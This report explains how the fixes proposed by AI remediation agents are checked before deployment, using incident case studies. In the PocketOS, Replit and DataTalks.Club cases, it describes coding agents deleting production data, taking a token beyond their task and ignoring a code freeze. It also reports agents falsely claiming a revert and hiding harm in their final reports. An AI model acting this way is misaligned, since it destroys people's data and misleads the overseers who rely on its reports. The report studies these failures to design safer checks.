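# Automated remediation by AI agents: checking that a fix is safe before it is deployed

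## What a remediation agent does and what makes a fix safe

Remediation is any change to a running system meant to end a fault or close a vulnerability, from restarting one program to rewriting its code. In automated remediation, software makes the change. Simple forms are old. Walcer, Guliani and colleagues recall in *Lessons Learned from Two Decades of Site Reliability Engineering* that Google ran scripts with names like "Autoreplacer" and "Babysitter" when it still had only two small data centres. Such scripts do the same thing every time. A remediation agent is an AI system, usually a large language model with access to tools, that first investigates a fault and then proposes a repair or carries it out.

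The repair changes the production system, the live system that customers depend on, and a bad repair can do more harm than the original fault. A safety check is any test that a proposed fix must pass before it may change that system.

### How an online service runs

An online shop often consists of dozens of small programs, called services or microservices, that call one another over the network. Each has a narrow job, such as holding the cart or taking the payment. Train Ticket, an application that researchers use as a test system, has 41 services. A service normally runs as several identical copies, called replicas. The replicas share the incoming requests, so one can crash without customers noticing.

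Many operators use Kubernetes, an open-source system, to maintain these copies. An engineer describes a desired state ("20 copies of this version") and Kubernetes continually adjusts the running system towards it. It also moves copies between machines, which complicates repair. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* that an action has to target the right level, which may be a single copy, the whole service, the machine underneath, or the controller that manages the copies.

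Calls between services account for much of the risk of repair. In *Rebooting Microreboot*, Bindschaedler (2026) used request records from the Chinese company Alibaba to work out how many services would be affected by restarting one. The median was 8 and the maximum was 177.

Engineers watch all this through telemetry: metrics (numbers over time, such as memory use), logs (lines of text that programs write as they run) and traces (the path of a single request between services). They also set service-level objectives, which are numerical targets such as answering 99.9% of requests. When the telemetry suggests that a service is missing its target, an alert pages the on-call engineer, the person whose turn it is to respond. At Google, that person typically has five minutes to acknowledge the page, according to *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano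 Llamas, 2026). "SRE" stands for site reliability engineering, the name for this work.

### An invented example: the leaking checkout

Suppose a shop's checkout service has 20 replicas, which together run at 60% of their capacity. The team releases a new version that leaks memory, meaning it holds on to data it no longer needs. Memory use climbs, the replicas slow down, and some customers cannot pay. A remediation agent has three options. It can restart replicas, which empties their memory, but the leak then begins again. It can also roll back the release, returning the service to the previous version, or patch the code.

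Zhao and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a payment service leaks, the services that call it keep retrying, and the extra traffic slows everything down. A restart may ease the symptoms for a while, but a rollback removes the cause. Even after a rollback, they count the service as recovered only once it meets its objective again and the queues behind it are back to an acceptable length.

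### The agent's loop

An agent that takes on such an incident goes through six steps: detect, diagnose, propose, check, execute and verify.

Detection starts with an alert, and alerts can be ambiguous when several faults are active at once. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) ran agents against live test applications with about six faults active at a time. Depending on the application, between 39% and 76% of alerts could have come from more than one of those faults.

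An agent diagnoses a problem mostly by reading information about the system. For the checkout, it would look at memory graphs, logs and the list of recent releases. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 repair problems and counted roughly 19 to 28 read-only commands before the first attempt to change anything.

A proposal has to name an action, a target and exact settings, because "roll back" alone is too vague to check or run. According to *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, when Google grades its own agent, it gives credit for a rollback only if the agent names the right program and version. In Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, a commercial product, the check that follows a proposal covers permissions, locks on particular resources and a list of forbidden commands. Google also estimates how risky the action is in the system's current state.

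Verification follows execution and is easy to do badly. A successful response from the tool shows only that the tool accepted the command, and a silent alert is only weak evidence that the fix worked. Clark and colleagues note that in ITBench, an older set of test problems, a script that only restarts things clears the alert in 8 of 18 repair problems without fixing the defect. Google's agent, AI Operator, waits for a set period after each action and stops if the alert clears. If the incident continues, it investigates again. When it cannot find the cause, or the case lies outside its limits, it escalates, handing the decision to a person.

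Carlesso and Medrano Llamas describe a simulated outage in which the loop runs twice. The agent proposes a restart, the engineer approves it, and the restart fails. The agent then notices that the failing job is the only unhealthy one in its cluster, which suggests that the fault is in the job's own program or settings rather than in the machines. It searches the recent changes, finds an error in a configuration push, and writes a change to revert it.

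Remediation agents vary in how much they do without a person. Help Net Security's *AWS gives DevOps teams an AI investigator for firewall incidents* (2026) describes an Amazon agent that finds the cause and presents a plan for review. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Unveils AI Agent Database Tools and Ops Agent at AWS re:Invent* reported that its successor became generally available in December 2026. Microsoft's customers choose between approving each action and letting the agent act alone. Google, which grades its agents on a scale of autonomy levels, lets AI Operator act alone in minor incidents. Systems in the research literature tend to do less on their own. Zhao and colleagues classified 22 systems by what their evaluations covered: 14 only gave advice, 6 investigated without changing anything, and 2 made changes.

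### Kinds of fix

Some fixes are mitigations, which restore service without necessarily removing the cause. *Generic mitigations* (Mace, 2020) argues that every service should have a few of these ready, because engineers can use them before they fully understand the outage. Examples are restarts, traffic shifts, extra capacity and rollbacks, though a rollback may also remove the cause.

| Fix | What it does | What it can break | Way back |
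|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | Stops a program and starts it afresh | Work in progress; services that call the program | Lost work stays lost |
| Traffic shift | Sends requests to other replicas or another region | Whatever receives the extra load | Send the traffic back |
| Scaling | Adds or removes replicas | Capacity, if it removes too many; shared databases and budgets, if it adds too many | Reverse the change in number |
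| Configuration change | Alters a setting, such as a memory limit or a routing rule | Everything that reads the setting | Restore the old setting |
| Rollback | Returns a service to an earlier version | Later bug fixes and security patches; data in a newer format | Release the newer version again |
| Code patch | Changes the program itself | Any behaviour that depends on the changed code | Another release |
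| Deletion and rebuilding | Removes a component or its data and creates it anew | Data that exists nowhere else | A backup, if one exists and works |

A restart can corrupt unfinished work in a service that keeps state in memory, even though it looks like the mildest entry in the table. In tests by Clark and colleagues, the command family that restarts services made up 29% to 40% of the changes by two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Deletion is the most drastic entry, and Microsoft's agent refuses all delete commands. Bindschaedler warns that a reversible action can still do harm before anyone reverses it, so the right-hand column doesn't show that an action is safe.

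### Three questions about one fix

Checking a fix means asking whether the diagnosis is right, whether the fix would end the fault (or, if it is a mitigation, at least restore the service), and whether it would harm anything that is healthy now. A fix can pass any two of these checks and fail the third, though people often treat them as one.

An example in Microsoft's documentation shows, perhaps unintentionally, a fix that works without a real diagnosis. An alert reports that memory on a server program has reached 94% after climbing for two hours. The agent finds no recent release, finds a record that a restart helped last time, and restarts the program. Memory falls to 42%, and the agent reports the incident as resolved. The restart restored the service without breaking anything, but nothing in the example explains why memory climbed, and the cause is presumably still there.

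Agents often fix failures they have misdiagnosed. In the tests by Clark and colleagues, agents whose first diagnosis was wrong still ended the failure in 22% to 62% of runs, depending on the agent and on how much unrelated noise the test contained. They sometimes matched a familiar symptom to a familiar remedy, and sometimes tried something else when the failure persisted. With a correct diagnosis, the rate was 68% to 89%. Diagnosis therefore helps a good deal, but a check that tested only the diagnosis would reject many working fixes and approve some useless ones. Mace argues that it is still necessary to know at least what kind of failure has occurred. An engineer who moves traffic off one instance because a new release causes errors there will see the same errors half an hour later, when the next instance gets the release.

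Tian and colleagues report the opposite case, in which the diagnosis was right but the fix did nothing. A deployment pointed at the wrong packaged version of a program, and the remedy was a rollback. Claude Code found the affected service, then tried two configuration changes that had no effect and a third that the test's policy layer rejected. It reached the rollback only two minutes before the test removed the fault anyway. All of its actions stayed within the services that the fault could affect, but none helped in time.

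Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, tried to measure how often this happens, using 302 incidents in a small test shop. Even when a method had correctly named both the faulty service and the type of fault, it chose an invalid action in 39.5% to 62.0% of cases. Typical errors included restarting a service when the fault lay in DNS, the system that translates names into network addresses, or when the incident required rolling back a traffic rule. The failure rate implied by Clark and colleagues' figures is much lower, at 11% to 32%. Part of the difference is probably that Qi and colleagues graded each plan against a fixed list of valid ones, while Clark and colleagues' agents could look at the result and try again. A safety check that runs before the first attempt is closer to Qi and colleagues' stricter test.

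A fix can also rest on a correct diagnosis and end the fault, but do damage elsewhere. Papapanagiotou and colleagues worry about this with rollbacks. When dozens of changes have gone in since the last good version, a rollback removes all of them, including any security patches. If the leaking checkout release had also closed a security hole, rolling it back would end the leak but reopen the hole, and the memory graphs would not show the new problem.

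A single probability of success doesn't show this kind of difference. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compares restarting a database with clearing a cache (a store of temporary copies), where each has a 70% chance of working. It gives the restart a blast radius of 0.70, on a scale where 1 is the whole system, and a reversibility of 0.25, roughly the chance of undoing it successfully and in time. Clearing the cache has a blast radius of 0.10 and a reversibility of 0.98. Most engineers would allow the cache to be cleared but would think hard before allowing the restart.

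The safety of a given command can also change over time. Moving traffic out of a data centre may be low-risk on an ordinary afternoon but high-risk at a regional peak, when the remaining sites have little spare capacity. A rollback is generally safe at Google, but not while the service is receiving a configuration push. A list of approved commands therefore can't establish that a fix is safe, because safety also depends on the system and its state at the time.

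### Doing nothing is also a choice

Sometimes a doubtful fix should not run. During a fifteen-minute global YouTube outage in 2016, engineers tried a risky form of load shedding, which means turning some requests away so that the rest get through. It did not end the outage, and it set off a cascading failure, in which the collapse of one part overloads the next. Walcer and colleagues concluded that the riskiness of a mitigation should scale with the severity of the outage, a rule that also permits a risky fix when everything is already down.

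But the fault keeps doing damage while everyone waits, and Google's engineers measure that damage in "Bad Customer Minutes". Dai and colleagues list waiting for more evidence, deliberate inaction and escalation as possible actions alongside a restart, so an agent has to weigh their consequences too.

Tian and colleagues ran each schedule of faults once with no agent, then compared how much user traffic failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds with and without an agent. The damage was about 150% of the no-agent level under the worst agent and 77% under the best. Each figure averages only three runs, so small differences mean little. The test also makes doing nothing look better than it otherwise would, because each fault went away by itself after four to twelve minutes, whereas a memory leak in a shop's checkout would not clear on a timer.

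A check that blocks every fix would therefore let no harmful fixes through, but it would still be unsafe. Sending more cases to people doesn't fully solve the problem either, even setting aside the time it takes them. In a test by Dai and colleagues, one method escalated 49.5% of its decisions and had a false remediation rate (fixes that failed or made the incident worse) of 13.8%. Their own method escalated only 36.5% and had a lower rate of 11.2%, which suggests that the choice of cases to escalate matters as well as the number.

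Even if all three options are refused, the checkout replicas will still restart, but at unplanned times. At 60% load, the 20 replicas carry as much work as 12 could handle at full capacity. They all run the leaking version, so several may run out of memory close together, and each crash pushes more work onto the rest. Kubernetes will then replace the crashed replicas with new ones running the same version.

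## Incidents in which an AI agent's fix caused the damage

Few public accounts resemble the leaking checkout, where an agent sets out to repair a live service. Most of the well-documented damage comes from coding agents, which write and run programs for a developer and often hold the developer's credentials. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the 199 that met its criteria, 67 involved coding agents and only 2 involved cloud operations.

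Reports that an AI agent caused damage need checking against primary sources. Wang and colleagues corrected 76 of their 253 records and found 2 more that the sources contradicted. According to one headline, an AI agent deleted the finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

Incident catalogues don't show how often agents fail. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists 487 records, including 92 failures in which no attacker played a part. Of those 92, 87 did real harm, but that share is probably inflated because people are more likely to report failures that do harm. A bad rollback that lengthens an outage by ten minutes may never reach a catalogue, so the public record over-represents severe incidents such as deleted databases.

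### AWS Cost Explorer, December 2025

The Financial Times reported in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter, that an AI agent had interrupted Cost Explorer for 13 hours in mid-December. Customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, use Cost Explorer to track their spending. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarizes the report in full.

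By their account, AWS engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make certain changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee told the newspaper that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervening. That suggests Kiro was attempting a repair, though neither the original fault nor Kiro's reasoning is public. An agent that rebuilds a live environment presumably assumes that the rebuild will be quick or that nobody needs the environment in the meantime, and if the newspaper's account is right, neither was true.

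According to the Financial Times, the engineers did not need a colleague's approval, although such changes normally require one. Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer who ran them and gave them the same permissions.

Amazon rejected this account the next day. It blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and argued that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual change. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company called the involvement of AI tools a coincidence. It said that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected". Amazon also told the Financial Times that it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

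Amazon also disputed the scale, saying that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions, left computing, storage and databases untouched, and prompted no customer inquiries. A spokesperson told Reuters that it was brief. It was much smaller than the AWS outage of October 2025, which Amazon attributed to a bug in its automation software. The Financial Times had also reported a second incident, involving another Amazon agent, but Amazon said it was entirely false that a second event had affected AWS.

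According to both accounts, a cost-management service was interrupted in December, AI tools were involved, and the engineer could change production without a colleague's review. In its statement, Amazon neither confirms nor denies the reported deletion. Afterwards the company made peer review mandatory for production access and added staff training.

These safeguards seem consistent with a simple user error, since reviewing access to production is an obvious response to a permissions mistake, although The Decoder finds the two hard to reconcile. But Amazon's explanation covers only part of the event. The role's broad permissions made a deletion possible, and if the Financial Times is right, the agent then chose to delete. A check on the proposed action could have stopped the deletion even with the role misconfigured.

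Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce the case by building an offline version and running models in it. Neither current models nor older, weaker ones caused the reported harm. The researchers point out that the public reports include the harmful command but little of the session that led to it, so the failure to reproduce the harm doesn't show that the reports are wrong.

### Amazon's retail site, March 2026

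Amazon's online store had four severe incidents in one week in March 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reports that one lasted six hours and prevented shoppers from checking out or seeing their account details and product prices.

Amazon said that in one of the week's incidents, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company did not say which incident it was or what the engineer was trying to do, so the advice may have had nothing to do with the six-hour outage. The tool's answer depended on the wiki page still describing the system, and the tool lacked information about the system's current state. A check was also missing, since Amazon said its systems had let the engineering team's error spread further than it should have. The company then updated its internal guidance.

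Kumar and colleagues put cases where a person acted on an AI's output in a separate class. It has 36 records, 31 of which involved real harm. A safety check that inspects only the commands an agent issues would miss all of these cases, because a person made the change.

Amazon and the press disagree about how much AI was to blame for the wider run of outages. The Financial Times and CNBC obtained internal documents. An early draft listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter, but the reference was deleted before the meeting to discuss it. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, wrote that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established and promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the shop. Fortune (2026) also relays a report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior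 colleague to approve AI-assisted changes.

Amazon replied that only one incident involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had introduced no new approval rules for engineers who use AI. It also said the Financial Times had already corrected some of its original claims. Much of this is consistent with the documents, because a draft can include a factor that later analysis leaves out, and a planned rule may never take effect.

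Amazon's own account of the wiki makes its statement that the cause was "unrelated to AI" harder to accept. Amazon could reasonably make the weaker claim that the page would have misled a human reader too. But a person who opens an old page may notice its date or retired product names, which a confident summary can leave out.

### PocketOS, April 2026

The best-documented case of 2026 happened on 24 April at PocketOS, which makes software that small car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in the staging environment, where developers try out changes away from customers. It ran into a credential mismatch and tried to clear the error by deleting a volume (a virtual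 disk) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider.

The agent searched for an access token, the digital key that Railway's interface requires, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. It then sent a single command, which deleted the volume holding the production database in nine seconds.

When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. The guess is consistent with the command, but the reply is weaker evidence than a confession, which is what Crane calls it, because a language model asked why it did something will give a plausible reason whether or not that reason is true.

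The deletion happened partly because the agent did not know what the volume contained or what the token could do. Crane, who had created the token to manage web domains, also did not know that it could delete volumes. The agent's written rules prohibited destructive commands unless the user asked for them, but nothing enforced those rules. Railway's interface carried out the deletion immediately, although the company's dashboard delayed the same action by 48 hours.

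On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day rebuilding bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. He believed the newer backups were gone because Railway stored them in the same volume as the original data.

Railway later recovered all of the customer's data. Abdelwahab, giving the company's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writes that Railway keeps separate disaster backups off site. He also disputes Crane's complaint that Railway offered no way to limit a token's access. Narrower tokens existed, but he concedes that the easiest route through the website produced one with access to the whole account. Railway now delays deletions through the API by 48 hours too.

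The two accounts differ on tokens and backups but give the same sequence of events, so this incident is stronger evidence than the Amazon cases. The agent was in effect doing remediation, though nobody had asked it to.

### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Two months earlier, Alexey Grigorev lost the live version of DataTalks.Club, a site with years of course data, while using Anthropic's Claude Code to move the site's infrastructure. The work relied on Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources and records the ones it manages in a state file.

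Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the loss to a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the real system from disposable duplicates. The agent treated the cleanup as safe and ran Terraform's destroy command against an out-of-date state file, without the information that this file described the live site. The command deleted the network, the services and the database. It also deleted the automated snapshots, according to Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*.

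Claude Code can request approval before it acts, but Grigorev had let it plan and execute the changes from end to end, and later wrote that this removed the checks that should have prevented the deletion. AWS support restored the data a day later from an internal snapshot.

Wang and colleagues rebuilt this case too. In the version with an old state file, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each ran three times without destroying anything. Three runs each are too few to rule out a failure that happens one time in ten, and Wang and colleagues had to guess at the conversation that preceded the command.

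### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, a software investor who founded SaaStr, spent nine days building a web application with Replit's coding agent. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* describes the task as building a front end for a database of business contacts. Lemkin then declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing, but the agent deleted the production database.

It is again unclear what the agent assumed. Tom's Hardware quotes its later remark that it "panicked instead of thinking", but this doesn't explain why it ran the command. The agent more clearly missed the fact that its development work and the live site shared one database. Two checks were missing: nothing separated test data from live data, and the freeze existed only as an instruction in a conversation.

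Wang and colleagues tested whether the shared database could explain the loss by building a project in which an agent has to fix a broken search. The project's automated tests recreate a table in the shared database, so an agent that runs them to check its fix wipes 1,206 production records. Current models did this in about half of the sessions. In 15 control sessions, where the tests used a temporary database, no records disappeared. The experiment shows that a shared database is enough to cause such a loss, though Replit's agent may have deleted the records in another way. When the researchers ran Codex and Claude Code as complete products, both asked for permission while the freeze was in effect.

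The agent told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the database. He tried one anyway and it worked, according to his post quoted in ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse*. Replit later introduced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan (Fortune, 2025).

### Google's Gemini command line, July 2025

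A few days later, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. According to Vanlightly in *Remediation*, the command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded and moved the files one at a time to a folder that did not exist.

Moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. Each subsequent file then takes the same name and replaces the one before it. This fits *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database, in which the moves overwrote all but one file. The agent then listed the original folder, found it empty and declared this stage of the work complete. Listing the destination before the second move would have exposed the mistake.

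Gupta asked the agent to undo the operation, but it could not, and the files were permanently lost. The agent's record of the session listed files in a location that the operating system had no trace of, so it was trying to reverse moves that had never happened.

### A patch to a live service, September 2025

Smaller failures appear in the public issue trackers where developers report problems with their tools. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 such reports. In one, a developer asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to patch a production service on Cloudflare Workers, a platform that runs customers' code on Cloudflare's network. The agent was supposed to add new code without changing the existing code.

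The agent changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. It also added a storage library, assuming it would run on this platform, but a component the library needed was missing there, and production crashed. Nobody had tried the patch in the environment where it would run. When the developer objected to the configuration change, the agent falsely replied that it had reverted the file. An emergency rollback restored the service after hours of work. This account rests on one user's report, though the researchers reviewed it by hand.

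### The failure modes

Six failure modes recur in these cases.

| Failure mode | Cases that support it |
|---|---|
| Wrong environment or target | PocketOS, DataTalks.Club, Replit |
| False belief about the result of an earlier command | Gemini, the Cloudflare Workers patch |
| Outdated guidance | Amazon retail, DataTalks.Club |
| Fix for a symptom | PocketOS; perhaps Cost Explorer |
| Borrowed permissions wider than the task | PocketOS, Cost Explorer, Replit |
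| No way back | Gemini; PocketOS and DataTalks.Club until the provider stepped in |

Only the Cost Explorer case appears to have begun as incident repair, and the evidence for that is one employee's remark. The developer on Cloudflare Workers asked for a patch to a live system. Three other cases began as coding or housekeeping tasks: building an application (Replit), a migration (DataTalks.Club) and moving files (Gemini). Amazon has not said what its retail engineer was doing.

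The same mechanisms probably apply to remediation agents, which also run destructive commands with live credentials. Their frequencies may differ, because a product built for operations usually has more checks around it than a coding tool on a laptop. Al Hasan and Biswas found that over 65% of the incidents they studied arose during bug fixing or setup and configuration, the coding work most like remediation. But developers presumably use agents for such work more than for anything else, so that figure alone isn't enough to conclude that repair is riskier than other tasks.

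Acting on the wrong environment or target was the most common cause among the 72 incidents in which Wang and colleagues found harm outside a laboratory, accounting for 23 of them. It looks much rarer in everyday use. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a study of 20,574 coding sessions, classified 2.87% of the problems it identified as operational errors, which include wrong paths and wrong targets. Agents corrected about a fifth of these errors themselves, often because the system returned an error at once. A deletion that succeeds on the wrong database returns no error, so an agent that relies on such feedback will not notice the mistake.

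Warning an agent about a hazard helps if the warning also states the consequence. Wang and colleagues took the rebuilt incidents that models failed most often, where they caused harm in 85% to 98% of sessions, and added a note after every tool output. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions when the note named both the hazard and its consequence, but in 58% when it named only the hazard. When the note repeated the user's rule, harm still occurred in 67% to 80% of sessions across the models tested, which is consistent with the failure of written rules at Replit and PocketOS.

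Better information doesn't always prevent the harm, though. The same researchers reran the harmful step of 208 sessions with small changes to what the agent saw. In 53 sessions, the agent had never seen the hazard, and a warning at least halved the harm. In another 42, the agent repeatedly took the harmful step even when shown a warning. Most of those 42 sessions came from two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

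In two incidents, the agent had a false belief about an earlier command. Gemini's agent never looked at the destination folder, and the agent on Cloudflare Workers reported a revert that had not taken place. Al Hasan and Biswas count 86 incidents in which an agent claimed without evidence to have done work. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message in 77 of 136 harmful sessions. A check has to read the state of the system directly, because the agent's own summary may be wrong.

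The tool at Amazon relied on an outdated wiki page, and the one at DataTalks.Club relied on an outdated state file. An outdated state file is easier to overlook because it is machine-written and looks authoritative. Files can become dangerously outdated within days. Al Hasan and Biswas describe an agent that relied on an eight-day-old file and tried to overwrite a working production environment.

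The evidence is thinner for incidents in which an agent treated a symptom instead of the underlying fault. At PocketOS, the agent deleted a disk to get rid of a credential error, though deleting a disk was never a plausible way to fix a mismatched credential. Kiro's rebuild may be another case, but nobody outside Amazon can tell without knowing the original fault. In a milder example from Al Hasan and Biswas, an agent responded to failing tests by disabling security logic. The tests then presumably passed, so a check of test results alone would have approved the change.

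In three incidents, the agent had broader permissions than its task required. Kiro acted with an engineer's role, Replit's agent held production credentials, and at PocketOS the agent took a token that nobody had given it. Kaya and colleagues tested whether small open models working on databases under restricted accounts would use an administrator's credential planted in an ordinary table. Agents used it in only 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had rejected a command. But one model, Qwen3.5-9B, used it in 20 of the 70 trials in which it saw the credential. Restricting an agent's account therefore gives less protection than it seems to if the agent can find a credential with more permissions.

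Kaya and colleagues observe that in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS incidents, instructions did not stop the agent and the data survived in a layer it could not reach. In two of the three, the owner needed the provider's help to use that layer. Gupta had no such layer, and his is the only one of these data losses that nobody reversed, although the agent's mistake, a failed command to create a folder, was the most trivial.

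## What the check must know about the running system

The commands that did the damage at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club would have been routine elsewhere. Developers often delete staging volumes and tear down duplicate cloud resources. In each case, the agent did not know that its target belonged to the live system.

Runtime evidence is information about the system as it is running now, as opposed to its code, its documentation or its state last week. A check can confirm from the text of a command that the command is permitted and correctly written, but it needs runtime evidence to judge whether the command will do harm.

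### The evidence, item by item

Checking a fix rarely requires every fact in this table. The safety of a restart depends mainly on spare capacity and what the program holds in memory, while the safety of a deletion depends mainly on recent use and backups.

| Fact | Question it answers | Where to find it | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity of the target and its environment | Is this the thing the agent means to change, and do customers depend on it? | The hosting provider's or cluster's live records | The agent deletes production in the belief that it is a test copy |
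| Current health | Is the target still failing, and are its neighbours well? | Metrics, health checks, error rates that users see | The agent repairs something that has recovered, or removes working machines |
| Spare capacity | Can the rest carry the load while the target is out? | Current load, number of working replicas, quotas | Healthy replicas become overloaded |
| Dependency graph and live traffic | Which services are calling the target now? | Traces and network traffic | Requests fail in services that nobody considered |
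| Other changes in progress | Is a person, a release or another tool changing the same thing? | Release records, open incidents, actions under way | One change overwrites or collides with another |
| Recent use of anything the fix removes | Does anything still read it or point to it? | Access logs and lists of references | The agent deletes something that is in use |
| Data held only in memory | What disappears when the program stops? | The program's queues, open sessions and design | Unfinished orders or uploads vanish |
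| State of backups | Is there a recent copy that the action cannot reach, and does it restore? | Backup records and the last test restore | A deletion becomes permanent |
| Confidence in the diagnosis | How good is the evidence that this fix suits this fault? | Independent sources that agree; the record of past diagnoses | The system bears the risk of a fix that was never going to help |

Google's risk check uses similar facts. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, it considers releases in progress, active incidents, other actions running at the same time, the time of day and the error budget, which is the amount of failure a service-level objective still allows.

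Some rows are harder to fill than they look. The search for recent use has to cover a long enough period, because a table used only for the year-end accounts will look abandoned for eleven months. The check also has to know where backups are stored, because a copy is no help if it is on the volume that the agent deletes. PocketOS's founder believed this was true of his backups.

Data in memory is easy to miss because it leaves few outward signs. Zhao and colleagues point out that any method that restarts an instance assumes that instances are replaceable. A checkout replica that keeps half-finished payments in memory is not replaceable, but on a memory graph it may look identical to a replaceable one that writes every order to a database before confirming it.

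### How many replicas can restart at once

At 60% load, the 20 checkout replicas carry 12 replicas' worth of work. If the agent restarts some of them, the others have to carry all of it until the restarted ones return. With *k* replicas out, the load on each remaining replica is

12 / (20 − *k*).

Restarting 5 replicas leaves 15 running at 80% of capacity, which they can probably manage. Restarting 10 would leave 10 with a load of 120% of their capacity. Requests would queue and time out, the calling services would retry, and a slow checkout would become an outage. Restarting 8 would put the remaining 12 at exactly 100%, with no room for more traffic.

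The answer changes if only the load changes:

| Load before the restart | Load on the rest after restarting 5 | Load on the rest after restarting 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (night) | 40% | 60% |
| 60% (ordinary afternoon) | 80% | 120% |
| 75% (sale) | 100% | 150% |

The command "restart 10 replicas" is harmless at night but harmful in the afternoon. The difference depends on a number that exists only at runtime, so nobody could detect it by reading the command, the program or the documentation.

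The formula also assumes that all replicas have equal capacity, share the traffic evenly and face a constant load. A memory leak undermines the first assumption. If the leak has slowed each replica to three quarters of its normal speed, the 15 that remain after a restart of 5 can do the work of only 11.25 healthy ones. They would have to run at about 107% of their capacity, so the restart that looked safe would overload them.

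An agent trying to end an incident quickly may skip this arithmetic or get it wrong. At Google, the tool that drains traffic from a site first checks the available capacity itself, using deterministic code. It applies the same rule whether an agent or a person calls it.

### The limits of telemetry

All the numbers in that calculation come from telemetry, which is always incomplete. Zhao and colleagues observe that reasoning cannot recover information that nobody recorded.

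Sampling is one reason for the gaps. Large systems can produce terabytes of traces a day, so most operators keep only a fraction of them. *Mint* (2024) examined traces from production systems and found that, with sampling, about 27% of engineers' searches for a trace returned nothing.

Random sampling is most likely to miss rare events. In the Train Ticket test application, *Gleaner* (2026) found that 24.3% of distinct request paths accounted for 82.3% of all traces. If a system keeps one trace in a thousand, and ten requests a day use an old payment interface, that interface will appear in the stored traces about once every hundred days. An agent that searches a month of traces will probably find no use of the interface and may conclude that it is safe to remove.

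Some systems keep only the traces that look abnormal. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (2025) points out that this leaves engineers with no normal traces for comparison.

Average load can hide how busy the affected replicas are. Suppose ten checkout replicas serve one region at 90% load and another ten serve a second region at 30%. The average is 60%, and the formula predicts a comfortable 80% when five are restarted. But if all five are in the busy region and traffic can't move between regions, the load on the five left there will be 180%. A five-minute average can also hide a thirty-second peak.

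The dependency graph is also incomplete because software builds it from traces, in which each operation records which operation called it. *Evaluating Asynchronous Semantics in Trace-Discovered Resilience Models* (2025) describes the usual method, which draws an arrow between two services whenever an operation in one calls an operation in the other, then merges the arrows from all the traces. This works only if every service passes on the request's identifier. If a service puts work into a custom queue without the identifier, the trace shows that work as a new request, unconnected to the original one.

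In *Backstitch*, Dang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in the microservices behind a large short-video platform. In July 2025, 673 of 1,133 services had at least one broken link of this kind. The breaks had gone unnoticed because the requests still succeeded. They can mislead a safety check by making a service appear to have no customer requests behind it when it has thousands.

Not every orphaned call is a missing link. Dang and colleagues inspected 1,088 such calls and found that only 15.6% were user requests that had lost their identifier. More than half were background jobs or work that developers had detached on purpose. Their repair agent cut the rate of breaks across the platform from 20.1% to 8.6% in 112 days, but the platform's graph still has gaps.

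Documentation won't fill all these gaps, because it describes the calls that designers intended and may omit retries, fallbacks and background jobs. Zhao and colleagues recommend recording missing observations explicitly, partly because well-instrumented services otherwise look more suspicious just because they produce more evidence. Doing the same would help a safety check avoid treating "callers unknown" as "no callers".

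Even complete telemetry mainly shows which events happened together or in sequence, and agents often mistake this for causation. In a benchmark by *Causely* (2026), a company that sells causal-analysis software, researchers asked Codex for the root cause of an incident that did not exist. Codex found connection errors in the checkout logs and blamed a restart of the product catalogue 74 minutes earlier, so an agent acting on that diagnosis would have tried to fix a working system.

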